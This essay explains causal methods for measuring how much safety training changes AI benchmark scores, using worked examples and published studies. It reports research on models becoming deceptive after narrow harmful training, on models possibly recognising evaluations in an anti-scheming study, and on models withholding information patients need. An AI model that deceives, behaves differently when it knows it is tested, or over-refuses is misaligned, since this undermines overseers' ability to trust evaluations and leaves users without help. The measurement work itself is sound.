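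Triple differences requires the benchmarks to respond equally strongly to capability. If the reading benchmark responded half as strongly, A's extra 5 index points would add only 3 points there, and triple differences would give 8 − 3 = 5 points instead of 2. If it responded one and a half times as strongly, the reading gap would be 9 points, and the training would seem to have lowered the score by a point. An analyst can rescale the reading gap to correct for this, but that requires knowing both slopes, which is the same information covariate adjustment needs.

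The safety training also must not affect the second score. A benchmark that rewards helpful answers to harmless requests would be a bad choice, because refusal training may make a model refuse some of them. If practice at thinking requests through improved A's reading, the method would subtract part of the training's effect. Suppose 2 of A's 15 points on reading came from the safety training. Capability then explains a gap of only 4 points, and the true effect is 4 points.

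#### A correction or only a check

When the reading scores are used only as a check, a gap of 6 is enough to indicate bias. Triple differences can be used even when the gap isn't zero, because it treats the 6 points as a measurement of the bias and subtracts them from the original estimate. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs* adds that if the gap really were zero, the original estimate would have been fine without the extra subtraction.

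A reading benchmark with half the slope would still work as a check, because its 3-point gap correctly shows that A's faster growth is a problem. It fails only when the analyst treats the 3 points as the whole bias and subtracts them.

Earlier generations can help show which use is justified. On the safety benchmark, A's gains in the two earlier generations differed from B's by −1 and 3 points. Similar differences on reading would give some support for subtracting. If A and B had gained equally on reading both times, the two benchmarks would evidently respond to different things.

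#### When the items differ

Subtracting one difference in differences from another can give the wrong estimate when the analyst has to adjust for covariates. Suppose A's faster growth adds 8 points to its lead on long items and 2 points on short ones, on both benchmarks. Two thirds of the safety items are long, so this growth adds 6 points to A's lead on the safety benchmark. Only a third of the reading items are long, so it adds 4 points on reading. If A's lead on the safety benchmark grew by 8 points in total, simple subtraction gives an effect of 4 points, when the true effect is 2. Reweighting the reading items to match the safety benchmark's mix of long and short items raises the reading figure to 6 and corrects the estimate to 2.

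Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that this is a general problem. Separate adjustments average over different mixes of units, when both should use the mix found in the treated group. Their solution compares the treated scores with each kind of untreated score in turn. Without covariates, and with A's and B's gains from the table, the calculation is

(18 − 15) + (18 − 10) − (18 − 9) = 2 points

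When there are covariates, the analyst adjusts each of the three comparisons to match the treated group's covariate mix before combining them. The choice of method can change the conclusion. When Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna re-examined China's emissions trading scheme, the usual regression gave a statistically significant effect on the share of low-carbon patents, while their own method gave a smaller effect that was not significant.

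### Synthetic control

An analyst can look for a better comparison instead of correcting the one with B. Synthetic control builds one by taking a weighted average of several developers' scores. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) describes the usual procedure. The analyst collects a *donor pool* of untreated units and chooses non-negative weights, adding up to one, that bring their average as close as possible to the treated unit before the treatment. After the treatment, the same weighted average estimates what the treated unit's outcome would have been without it.

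In Abadie's main example, the treated unit is West Germany and the treatment is reunification in 1990. Because no single country had a similar enough economy, the comparison is a mix of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands, which followed West German income per person closely from 1960 to 1990. Readers can see which countries make up the mix and judge whether they are suitable. The weights depend only on data from before the treatment, so an analyst can fix them before looking at the results.

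For A, an equal mix of developers B and H matches all three earlier generations perfectly.

| Generation | A | B | H | Average of B and H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 41% | 47% | 44% |
| 2 | 51% | 49% | 53% | 51% |
| 3 | 60% | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% | 77.4% | 71.2% |

The estimated effect is 78 − 71.2 = 6.8 points, still far above the true effect of 2 points. The capability indexes of B and H rose by an average of 8 points in the last generation, while A's rose by 12. At a slope of 1.2, this 4-point difference accounts for the 4.8-point error.

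The reasoning behind synthetic control explains why the match was misleading. Abadie uses a model in which each developer has hidden traits, and the influence of those traits on the score changes over time:

untreated score = common trend + (influence of traits at that time × developer's traits) + chance

Difference in differences requires the influence of unobserved traits on scores to stay constant over time, while synthetic control allows it to change if the weighted average of untreated units has the same traits as the treated unit. A close match in earlier scores over a long period is evidence that the traits match. But if the trait is skill at large-scale reinforcement learning, which hardly affected safety scores until the latest generation, the earlier scores contain almost no information about it, and no choice of weights based on them can match it.

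A short history also makes accidental matches likely. With only three scores to reproduce, some mix of ten developers may fit well just because their chance errors line up. Abadie calls this over-fitting and warns that it gets worse with noisy outcomes, few earlier periods and many donors. The usual safeguard is to choose the weights using the early periods and test them on later ones, but A has barely enough generations to try this once. Monthly tests of deployed models would provide more scores, though each score would add less information when the versions share a base model.

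Synthetic control is also difficult to use for a developer at the frontier. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the weighted average can't exceed the highest score in the donor pool. If H didn't exist and A had always led every other developer, the closest match might be B alone, which was 5 points behind A in the third generation. The estimated effect would be the difference between A's 78% and B's 65%, or 13 points, which includes A's earlier 5-point lead. Abadie recommends against using the method when the match is this poor. Matching on changes in scores instead of levels sometimes helps, but it also makes the data noisier.

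#### Synthetic difference in differences

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018), in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, combine the two methods to handle the constant lead. Their weighted average of untreated units only has to run parallel to the treated unit's earlier scores, because the final step subtracts the constant gap that remains. They also add a penalty that spreads the weights over more untreated units, and they give more weight to the earlier periods that best predict those units' later scores.

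They tested the method on a cigarette tax that California introduced in 1989, using 38 other states and 19 years of earlier data.

| Method | Estimated change in packs per person per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference in differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

California's trend before the tax was clearly not parallel to the other states' average, so the first estimate probably exaggerates the tax's effect. Arkhangelsky and colleagues consider the last estimate more credible. The estimates differ by a factor of two, even though the data are far richer than any available for AI developers.

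For A, the new method would remove the 5-point lead over B that distorted the synthetic control estimate, but not the bias from A's latest jump in capability. With equal weights on B and H, the estimate is again 6.8 points, because the weights still come from generations before the jump.

### Interrupted time series, discontinuities and instruments

Some designs rely on an event that changed the safety training for reasons unrelated to capability. Such events are uncommon in AI development, but a few kinds are plausible.

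An *interrupted time series* follows one developer and tests for a break in its scores when the treatment begins. A straight line through A's first three generations predicts 67.7% for the fourth, so the estimated effect is about 10 points. This estimate is even worse than the one from difference in differences, because a straight line doesn't account for any of the acceleration in capability. The design would work better on a model already in service. If a developer changed only the refusal training in an update, and evaluators had tested the model every day for a month before and after, a sudden jump on the date of the update would be good evidence of an effect. Abadie notes that the design suits large, immediate effects and has trouble with gradual or delayed ones. An undisclosed coding improvement in the same update would also distort the estimate.

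*Regression discontinuity* compares units just above and just below a cutoff that determines which units get the treatment. König and colleagues describe a study of how models split text into tokens. A word fragment gets its own token only if it ranks high enough on a list, and the cutoff is fairly arbitrary, so fragments just either side of it should be nearly alike.

Regulation could create a similar cutoff for safety training. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, so its developer has extra duties to test it and reduce its risks. Models just above and just below that line might differ little except in their safety work. However, few models are likely to be close enough to the line for this comparison, and a developer can choose to stay just below it. The leading models are also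 far above the line, so the result might not apply to them.

A cutoff inside the training data would provide many more cases. If A gave every request a harm score and used only those scoring above 0.9 for refusal practice, an analyst could compare the finished model's responses to requests scoring 0.91 and 0.89. But practice on requests above the cutoff would probably also improve refusals of those just below it. The same spillover undermines difference in differences inside a training run.

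An *instrumental variable* changes how much safety training a model gets, has no other route to the score, and is unrelated to the confounders. Suppose a supplier's technical failure leaves some models, effectively at random, with half the planned refusal practice, and they score 1 point lower on average. Then

effect of the full practice = 1 / 0.5 = 2 points

A new law with a fixed start date might also work as an instrument if some models finished training just before it and others just after. But the law could also affect scores in another way, by leading developers to delay releases and use the time for other improvements. The instrument must also change the training substantially. If the failure had removed only 5% of the practice, an error of 0.1 points in the scores would move the estimate by 2 points.

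Frauen and colleagues mention an instrumental-variable method for removing confounding during alignment, but measuring the effect of safety training on a benchmark still requires a suitable event. Instruments may be more useful for repairing a noisy capability index. An analyst can split the general benchmarks into two halves, calculate an index from each, and estimate the slope as

slope = covariance(safety score, index 2) / covariance(index 1, index 2)

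with every quantity measured as a change between generations. If the errors in the two halves are unrelated, they drop out of both covariances, and with enough developers the slope returns from 0.96 to 1.2. Errors that the halves share, such as those from a developer tuning its models to popular benchmarks in general, remain.

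## Running an experiment on the same base model

Developer A can build a version of its new model without the safety training, so it doesn't have to estimate what that version would have scored. A takes a copy of the new model saved just before the safety training began and continues training it on ordinary requests instead. Suppose this control copy scores 76%. The model with the safety training scored 78%, so the safety training raised the score by 2 points.

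Both models start from the same weights. Whatever A's better pretraining added to the capability index is in both and cancels out when they are compared, so capability growth between generations is no longer a confounder. A doesn't need developer B's scores or the parallel-trends assumption. The two training runs must differ only in their safety content, apart from chance, but A can arrange most of that itself.

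Public scores put the total effect between 0.8 and 3.2 points. The experiment also narrows this range, because A can measure capability in both models.

| Control copy's capability index | Control copy's safety score | Total effect | Effect at fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point above the safety-trained model's | 77.2% | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| The same | 76% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 1 point below | 74.8% | 3.2 points | 2 points |

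The total effect is simply the difference between the two safety scores. Only the last column requires the capability slope, which is 1.2 here.

### The procedure

A should settle the details before it sees any scores:

1. Start from the last copy saved before the first step of the safety training under study.
2. Give the control copy the same number of training examples, of similar length and format, with the same training method and settings but no safety content.
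3. Put both copies through every later stage. If coding practice follows refusal practice in A's recipe, the control copy gets the coding practice too.
4. Repeat the whole pair with new random seeds, as often as the noise in the scores requires.
5. Run the same safety benchmark, general capability tests and harmless requests on every copy, and don't tell the graders which copy wrote which response.

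Both copies in a pair can use the same seed, so that they see any shared examples in the same order. This removes some of the chance variation, and the repeats show how much is left. Researchers should also try as many versions of the control copy as of the safety-trained one, so that selection doesn't favour either.

The answers in the control material need checking as well. Developers often use another model to write training answers, and that model has probably had safety training. If its answers to ordinary requests are full of warnings and refusals, the control copy will learn some caution from them, and the experiment will underestimate the effect of safety training.

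Using the same base model doesn't correct flaws in the benchmark. In the anti-scheming experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, for example, part of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

### Does the effect survive later training?

Scores taken right after safety training may overstate its effect on the finished model, because later training stages can undo some of it. Plaut (2026) examined this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* by training the same models for safety and helpfulness in different orders.

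The four models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. Their developers had already given them some safety training, so the experiment measures the effect of adding more. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks for AI agents. One language model simulates the agent's tools, and another gives the agent separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

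Most ToolEmu requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user says a patient needs a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say how much. Qwen originally guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's record. After the safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

To make the training data, Plaut collected attempts at every task from 27 models and paired better attempts with worse ones. Plaut then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, to make each of the four models more likely to produce the better attempt. "Better" meant safer in safety training and more helpful in helpfulness training. Some models had one kind of training, some had both in either order, and some were trained on an average of the safety and helpfulness scores.

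Two precautions are worth copying. For each of three random seeds, the experiment used 72 tasks for training and the other 72 for testing. It also used two judge models and scored each trained model with the judge whose ratings had not shaped its training data, so merely learning one judge's quirks would have done little to raise a model's test scores.

The main result is the share of the safety gain that remained after helpfulness training:

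persistence = [safety(S, then H) − safety(H only)] / [safety(S only) − safety(H only)]

Plaut found that persistence, the share of the safety gain that remains after helpfulness training, averaged 84% at both training strengths tested. As an example, suppose models with only helpfulness training averaged 1.0 on safety, those with only safety training 2.5, and those with safety training followed by helpfulness training 2.26. Persistence would then be (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 84%. Individual results ranged from 64% to 105%, with the values above 100% probably due to noise. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the gain in helpfulness.

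Safer models were also less helpful. Across all the trained models, a downward-sloping straight line relating the change in safety to the change in helpfulness accounted for 77% of the variation. Training on both scores together produced a result on the same line. The training data included better behaviour, in attempts that gathered information first and then acted safely, but the models didn't learn it. A developer who reported only the safety scores from this experiment would leave out a large loss of helpfulness.

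The helpfulness-only models are an imperfect control for the models that had both kinds of training, because they had one round of training instead of two. Giving them a first round on neutral examples would have separated the effect of the safety content from the effect of extra training. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety training. Earlier experiments with chat models suggest the opposite result, since even harmless further training eroded refusals. I wouldn't assume the 84% applies to A's model. A can get its own figure by testing both copies right after the safety training and again after the last stage of its recipe.

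### Matched control training

The best control material resembles the treatment in everything except the part under study. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) came close to using such a control in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, though with harmful training instead of safety training. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated requests.

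They trained each of eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, which gave 104 models, and made a control for every one. For 12 of the datasets, the control trained on exactly the same prompts, with good answers in place of the bad ones. They then tested eight kinds of misbehaviour on topics outside the training data and calculated

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

The shift is the rise in the misbehaviour rate that the training caused, divided by the largest rise possible. A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, because the rate rose 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

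| Behaviour | Harmful training | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 | 0.191 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| Average of all eight behaviours | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

On average, the controls barely changed, so extra training on these topics did not cause the models' misbehavior. Deception was an exception, since training on good answers reduced it. Harmful training therefore raised deception by 0.429 compared with no further training, and by 0.543 compared with training on good answers to the same prompts.

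In one control, Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code data was also the only control set that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. Domingues and colleagues therefore treat that model's insecure-code result as possibly confounded.

Safety training is harder to match in this way. Refusal practice uses dangerous requests, and the control copy can't be trained on neutral answers to them, because refusals are the treatment being tested and helpful answers would teach it to be dangerous. A's best option is probably to use harmless requests on the same subjects, such as questions about laboratory safety instead of requests for poisons. Honesty practice is easier to match, since the control copy can answer questions in the same format that create no incentive to mislead.

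#### A threshold for capability loss

A model may give worse answers because the training damaged it. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested science knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following before and after training. They flagged a result as potentially confounded if the average score fell by more than 5 percentage points while misbehaviour rose.

Two models lost more than that on average over the 13 datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points and also had the largest shift in misbehaviour, 0.565, so some of that shift may be due to lost capability. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points but had a shift of only 0.217.

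A threshold like this is useful for flagging large losses, but it doesn't measure the bias. Losses of 4.9 and 5.1 points fall on opposite sides of the threshold, though they could affect the score almost equally. Comparing each model with its control is more informative. The harmful training lowered capability by 1.36 points on average, while the controls gained 0.14, a difference of 1.5 points.

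Domingues and colleagues argue that this is too little to explain the results, because capability changes correlated only weakly with misbehaviour. A weak correlation can still have a steep slope, but a simple calculation supports their conclusion. On the four behaviours they score against a reference answer, the harmful training produced an average shift 0.28 larger than the controls did. If a 1.5-point loss explained all of that difference, each point lost would produce a shift of about 0.19. Gemma-3-4B, which lost 5.85 points, should then have shifted by an average of about 1.1 on those behaviours, but it shifted by about 0.27.

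A safety experiment needs a check that flags both increases and decreases in capability, since the training might cause either. If the check flags a change, the analyst should keep the pair of models and report both the total effect and the effect at fixed capability.

#### When nothing happens

Qwen3.8-27B had an average shift of 0.001. It could be unusually resistant to bad influences, but it also showed no increase in hallucination or sycophancy after training aimed at those behaviours. Domingues and colleagues suggest a technical explanation. They trained adapters rather than the full weights, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers the adapters did not reach the part that combines information from different words.

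A null result from A's experiment could have a similar cause. Before concluding that its safety training doesn't work, A should check that the trained copy has learned to refuse requests like those it was trained on.

Even a large difference within a single pair could be partly due to chance. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each dataset, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs. They also contradict themselves on whether a model and its control shared a seed. The average difference over 104 pairs is much more reliable than the difference within any one pair.

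### What published pairs can show

Outsiders can't usually make a control copy of a commercial model, but many developers of open models publish the base model as well as the finished one. The two share a pretraining run, so the difference between them shows what all the later training did together. Pairs from successive generations can also separate two sources of change:

change in finished models = change in base models + change in what later training adds

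Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used pairs in this way in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people in psychology experiments and measured how well each language model predicted them. Qwen base models improved with each generation, but post-training made the predictions worse, by an amount that grew with each generation. The table gives the average gap between base and instruction-tuned models in standard deviations.

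| Generation | Loss of human-likeness from later training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

Someone who looked only at the finished models would see only the net effect of these two opposing trends. A safety score could likewise rise from one generation to the next because the base models improved, even if the training done on top of them contributed less than before.

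Human-likeness isn't the same as safety, however, and comparing the pairs doesn't show which step of the later training reduced it. Refusal practice could be one cause, since people in experiments rarely refuse to answer, but Binz and colleagues also found losses after training for step-by-step reasoning and for handling images. They also tested Centaur, a model that researchers had trained on human responses, and found that this training improved its predictions of people's behavior, even on new tasks. So further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like. The content of the training evidently matters, but a finished Qwen model has been trained on many kinds of content.

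Base models are also hard to score on safety benchmarks. Binz and colleagues could measure the probability each model assigned to a given human response, which works equally well before and after later training. Most safety benchmarks require a written answer, and a base model may continue a dangerous request by writing further dangerous requests. If the judge marks that as safe, the base model looks safer than it should. Part of the gap between the base model and its trained version then comes from the trained version having learned to hold a conversation.

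#### Public pairs beside a controlled experiment

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of evidence in one project. They examined how later training changes what happens inside a model when it shows two unwanted behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck repeating the same text. For each model, they found a small set of internal units whose activity predicted the behaviour. They then measured how reliably those units distinguished good responses from bad ones, and how much the behaviour changed when they turned the units up or down.

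Wang, Yang and colleagues compared repetition in ten public pairs of base and finished models, from Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters to Qwen with 32 billion, and found no consistent pattern. By one measure, the finished model was more reliable than its base model in five pairs and less reliable in the other five. The units' influence on repetition increased in seven of the ten pairs. The researchers point out that the finished models may combine imitation of example answers, preference training, data filtering and undocumented steps, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of a given change.

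In the controlled experiment, every run started from the same Llama 3.1 8B base model and used the same data and tests. Some copies were trained to imitate example answers, some were trained with DPO, and some were trained with imitation followed by DPO. For each behaviour, copies were trained both to increase it and to decrease it. An overlap score then measured how closely the internal pattern linked to the behaviour still matched the base model's, with 1 meaning no change.

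The overlap averaged 0.939 after DPO and 0.745 after imitation, and DPO didn't restore the original pattern in copies already trained by imitation. This contrast can't be seen in the public pairs, because they don't include versions trained with only one of the two methods. However, the controlled result comes from one fairly small model, and DPO alone usually had modest effects on the other internal measures too, so it may have been the weaker treatment.

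Public pairs let researchers compare models from many developers and in many sizes without training any themselves, and a result that appears in nearly all of the pairs is worth explaining. But to learn whether safety training explains it, researchers have to train copies of the same base model that differ only in their safety training.

The best public substitute would be checkpoints saved before and after each stage of post-training. If refusal training were a separate stage, the change in benchmark scores across that stage would be close to the effect of refusal training. But without a control copy, the change would also include the effect of training for longer.

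### Crossing safety training with model size

Repeating the experiment at several model sizes shows how the effect changes as models grow. The same training can add fewer points to a strong model than to a weak one. A crossed experiment tests two copies of the model at each size, one with the safety training and one without. The table shows invented results for one family of models.

| Parameters | Score without safety training | Score with it | Effect in points | Effect in log-odds |
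|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 60% | 10 | 0.41 |
| 4 billion | 60% | 69% | 9 | 0.39 |
| 16 billion | 70% | 78% | 8 | 0.42 |

In percentage points the effect shrinks, but in log-odds it is nearly constant. An analyst can describe both possibilities with

log-odds = α + β × log N + T × (γ + δ × log N)

Here N is the number of parameters, and T is 1 for copies with the safety training and 0 for the rest. The effect at size N is γ + δ × log N. In this family δ is about zero, so an effect of roughly 0.41 is a reasonable guess for the next size up.

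The guess can replace a control copy that is too expensive to train. Suppose the developer's released model has 64 billion parameters and scores 86%, which is 1.82 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.41 gives 1.41, or about 80%, so the training probably added about 6 points. Continuing the sequence 10, 9, 8 in percentage points would give 7. The two answers are close because the jump in size is modest, and they would differ more over a larger jump.

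Carrying a small-model result to a frontier model is reasonable if several things are true:

- The effect is steady, or changes smoothly, over at least three sizes.
- The small models come from the same family and generation, with the same later training in the same order.
- They can already do whatever the benchmark depends on, such as reading a cipher.
- They recognise tests about as often as the large model does.
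- At least one comparison at a larger size has come out as the smaller ones predicted.

A small model from the same family and generation as A's new model is likely to be a better guide than another developer's large model. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how far harmful training shifted its behaviour. Within a family and generation, size made little difference. The shift was 0.217 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.220 with 12 billion, and for Qwen3 it was 0.236 with 8 billion and 0.197 with 32 billion. The shift varied far more between families and generations. It was 0.079 for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters and 0.306 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion.

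Developers will most want to skip the last condition, but it is the only direct protection against an effect that changes suddenly with scale. A compromise is to run the crossed experiment on small models, then train one control copy near full size.

### Several experiments in one run

Some safety measures begin in pretraining, where a control copy costs as much as training a new model. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, propose combining several pretraining experiments in a single run. Each experiment adds a small amount of its own data to the training data and has its own test. One run might include invented facts to study how models learn them and repeated passages to study memorisation.

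The danger is interference, where one experiment changes the result of another. Training a model on invented facts about a fictional town is unlikely to affect how well it memorises a poem. Safety interventions are much more likely to interfere, because developers want their effects to spread.

For example, if a developer adds refusal practice and honesty practice to the same run and the refusal score rises from 70% to 77%, the developer can't tell from that run alone how much each contributed. Some of the 7-point gain may have come from the honesty practice, if it taught the model to be more careful in general.

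Training four copies of the same base model can show whether two kinds of safety training interfere with each other. Suppose the refusal score is 70% with neither kind, 76% with refusal training, 72% with honesty training and 77% with both. Refusal training then adds 6 points on its own but 5 when combined with honesty training, so the interference is one point. If a developer runs this test from a copy saved late in pretraining and finds almost no interference, it has some reason to trust a run that combines both kinds. The test is weaker for material that would appear early in pretraining, because the late copy has already learned so much else.

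### Cost and safety steps spread through the recipe

For training that comes after pretraining, the computation an experiment needs depends on how much of that training a developer has to repeat. If the later stages took 4% of a model's total computation, repeating all of them ten times would take 0.4 times the computation used to train the original model. If they took 18%, Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1, it would take 1.8 times as much. Starting from a copy saved just before the safety training reduces the computation for each repeat, unless months of other training follow.

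Academic researchers reach the limit much sooner. Plaut's experiment took about 400 GPU-days, spread over 480 combinations of model, order, settings, judge and seed. The available machines could train only adapters, not the full weights, even though the largest model had just 14 billion parameters. The computation for that experiment is trivial for a frontier developer, but training a single full-size control copy is not, and it takes up machines and staff that could be working on the next release.

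This experiment is harder to run when safety work starts in pretraining and continues through later stages, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, because no saved copy of the model is free of safety training.

A developer can still run a narrower experiment. If a training run mixes safety examples with ordinary ones, the developer can train a control copy with each safety example replaced by an ordinary one at the same place in the sequence. If the graders in reinforcement learning deduct marks for unsafe answers, the developer can train a control copy without that deduction. Either experiment measures the effect of one component given the rest of the training, and the developer should describe it that way.

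The effects of removing each component separately don't add up to the effect of the whole programme. Filtering the pretraining data and practising refusals, for example, might prevent many of the same failures. If either one alone would raise the score by 7 points, and the two together by 8, then removing just one would lower the score by only 1 point, and a critic might call that component useless. These two losses add up to 2 points. The developer would discover the other 6 only by removing both components, which takes a new pretraining run or a smaller model.

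### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Outsiders would have to guess far less if developers published more of what they already measure. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call on AI companies to report evaluation results from before and after they apply mitigations, which are measures that make a model safer. The earlier results show what a model could do if someone got round its safeguards, and the later ones show whether the safeguards work.

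They argue that either result alone can mislead. A model may seem safe only because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, in which case its safeguards may fail on a stronger successor. Strong refusals are also weak evidence of how much damage a thief could do with the model's weights.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice, OpenAI had published results from before and after safety mitigations for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported the dangerous capabilities of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, and Google had reported only results after mitigation for Gemini 1.5. Those models are now old, and the companies' reporting practices may have changed.

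The same project shows how little outsiders can do without access to a model from before mitigation. Bowen and colleagues had no such access, so they estimated capability from the released models' answers to chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both got between 70% and 75% right. The researchers then rewrote the questions as realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with fewer than 15%. Chemistry knowledge can't explain that difference, but o1 also reasons at length before answering, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of safety training alone.

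The proposal pairs a test of dangerous capability before mitigation with a test of compliance afterwards, so the difference between the two scores wouldn't measure the effect of safety training. To measure that, the developer would have to run the same safety benchmark and the same general capability tests on both versions of the model.

A developer running this experiment would also have to say how it made the pre-mitigation version. A copy saved before safety training is different from a finished model given extra training to stop it refusing, because the extra training may also have removed other behaviors. The same question applies to Anthropic's helpful-only variants. Since "mitigation" can include filters outside the model, the developer should report the post-mitigation results both with and without those filters.

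A developer worried about publishing details of dangerous capabilities could release the scores without the test items. Bowen and colleagues also want government AI security institutes to have access to pre-mitigation models, under strict security. An institute with both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions could run a benchmark the developer had never seen, which would check the reported difference and guard against the developer preparing for the test.

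## Working out the uncertainty of the estimate

Even if A's and B's scores would have risen equally without the safety training, the 8-point estimate could be wrong by chance. The scores would have been slightly different with other test items, or if A and B had trained the same models again with other random seeds. Something particular to one developer, such as a better data supplier that outsiders don't know about, could also have changed its score. An interval around the estimate has to allow for each kind of variation that affects the claim.

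| Claim | Items | Training runs | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's new model handles requests of this kind more safely than its old one | Yes | No | No |
| The safety training raises the score of models built with A's recipe, according to A's own experiment | Yes | Yes | No |
| The safety training raised A's score by 8 points, according to the comparison with B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Such training works for developers in general | Yes | Yes | Yes, with several treated developers |

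A model's responses can also vary when it answers the same items twice. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) measured this variation for an auditing tool that scores models from 0 to 100. For models with their safeguards intact, a single run of the audit was typically 8.3 points from the average of ten runs, while an average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. The second figure understates the error because the nine runs were among the ten. If runs vary independently, an average of ten would typically still be nearly 3 points from the average of an unlimited number of runs.

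### The error from test items

Suppose each of the four scores comes from 500 independent items. A score p then has a variance of p(1 − p)/500, and the variances add up even though some of the scores are subtracted:

(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 500 = 0.00177

The square root is 0.042, so the standard error of the estimate is about 4.2 points. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.2, or about −0.3 to 16.3 points. A's own 18-point rise is much more clearly above zero, with an interval of about 12 to 24 points, but subtracting B's change adds the noise in B's two scores.

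This calculation assumes that each model answered a different set of 500 items. If all four answered the same ones, the analyst can calculate a difference in differences for each item, counting a safe response as 1 and an unsafe one as 0:

d = (A new − A old) − (B new − B old)

The estimate is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √500. Some requests are hard for every model, and much of that shared difficulty cancels out in d. If the results of any two models correlate at 0.5 across items, the standard error falls to about 3.0 points and the interval narrows to about 2 to 14.

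Resampling gives a similar answer without a formula. *SafeEvo* (2026) used the same 159 harmful prompts to compare two ways of training a model. It repeatedly drew 159 prompts from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two methods each time. The spread of the results shows how much the difference depends on the choice of prompts.

Items also have to be independent to count separately. If A's 500 items were 100 requests in five wordings each, and a model always treated the five alike, the standard error would be 9.4 points instead of 4.2. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a medical benchmark that tests whether models withhold information patients need, shows how much this can matter. One analysis used 8 pairs of scenarios, with each scenario posed once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. The models included more of the necessary information when answering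 doctors. The difference was 13.1 percentage points where safety training might discourage an answer and 1.7 points elsewhere.

The difference of 11.4 points had a p-value below 0.0001 when the analysis used the 2,484 individual grades as the units, and 0.07 when it used the 8 pairs. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The p-value based on pairs is the better guide to whether the result would hold for new scenarios.

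### Variation between training runs

Adding test items doesn't measure how the score would have differed if A had trained its model again. Wankmüller (2022), in *Drawing Causal Inferences About Performance Effects in NLP*, points out that resampling the test set leaves out variation from training, because a method trained on different data may answer the same item differently. Changing only the random seed can also change the answers, since the seed determines things like the order of the training examples.

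Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much safety scores vary with the random seed in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They further trained two small open models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and data, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. That 9-point gap is larger than the estimated effect of A's training, although randomness in the responses contributed to the gap. The further training made the models less safe in every combination, so the direction of the effect was clear, although its size was sometimes uncertain.

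Other experiments have found less variation. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) measured how much refusal two versions of a model lost during preference training. Over three seeds, the average losses were 9.1 and 6.8 points, and the difference of 2.3 points had a standard deviation of only 0.4. But a standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise. If the results are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.5 points.

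Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between seeds was roughly twice the item error on a 1,000-item language benchmark. These results differ too much to provide a standard correction for A, and Fraser and colleagues' models had only 1 and 7 billion parameters, so A should measure the variation in its own recipe.

An average over seeds estimates the effect of safety training on a typical run of A's recipe. The effect on the one model that A released may differ, because that run may have been lucky or unlucky. A developer deciding whether to use the training again needs the average.

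An average over ten seeds of A's recipe, however precise, describes only that recipe. Wankmüller argues that to claim a method works in general, researchers have to define a population of training systems, draw a random sample from it, and run each sampled system with and without the method. The average difference then estimates the effect in that population.

The number of runs also limits what A's own experiment can detect. The control copy scored 2 points lower than the safety-trained model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, and using the same seed for both copies doesn't reduce the variation in their difference, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A would then need about 18 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 2 points, however many benchmark items it used.

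### Variation between developers

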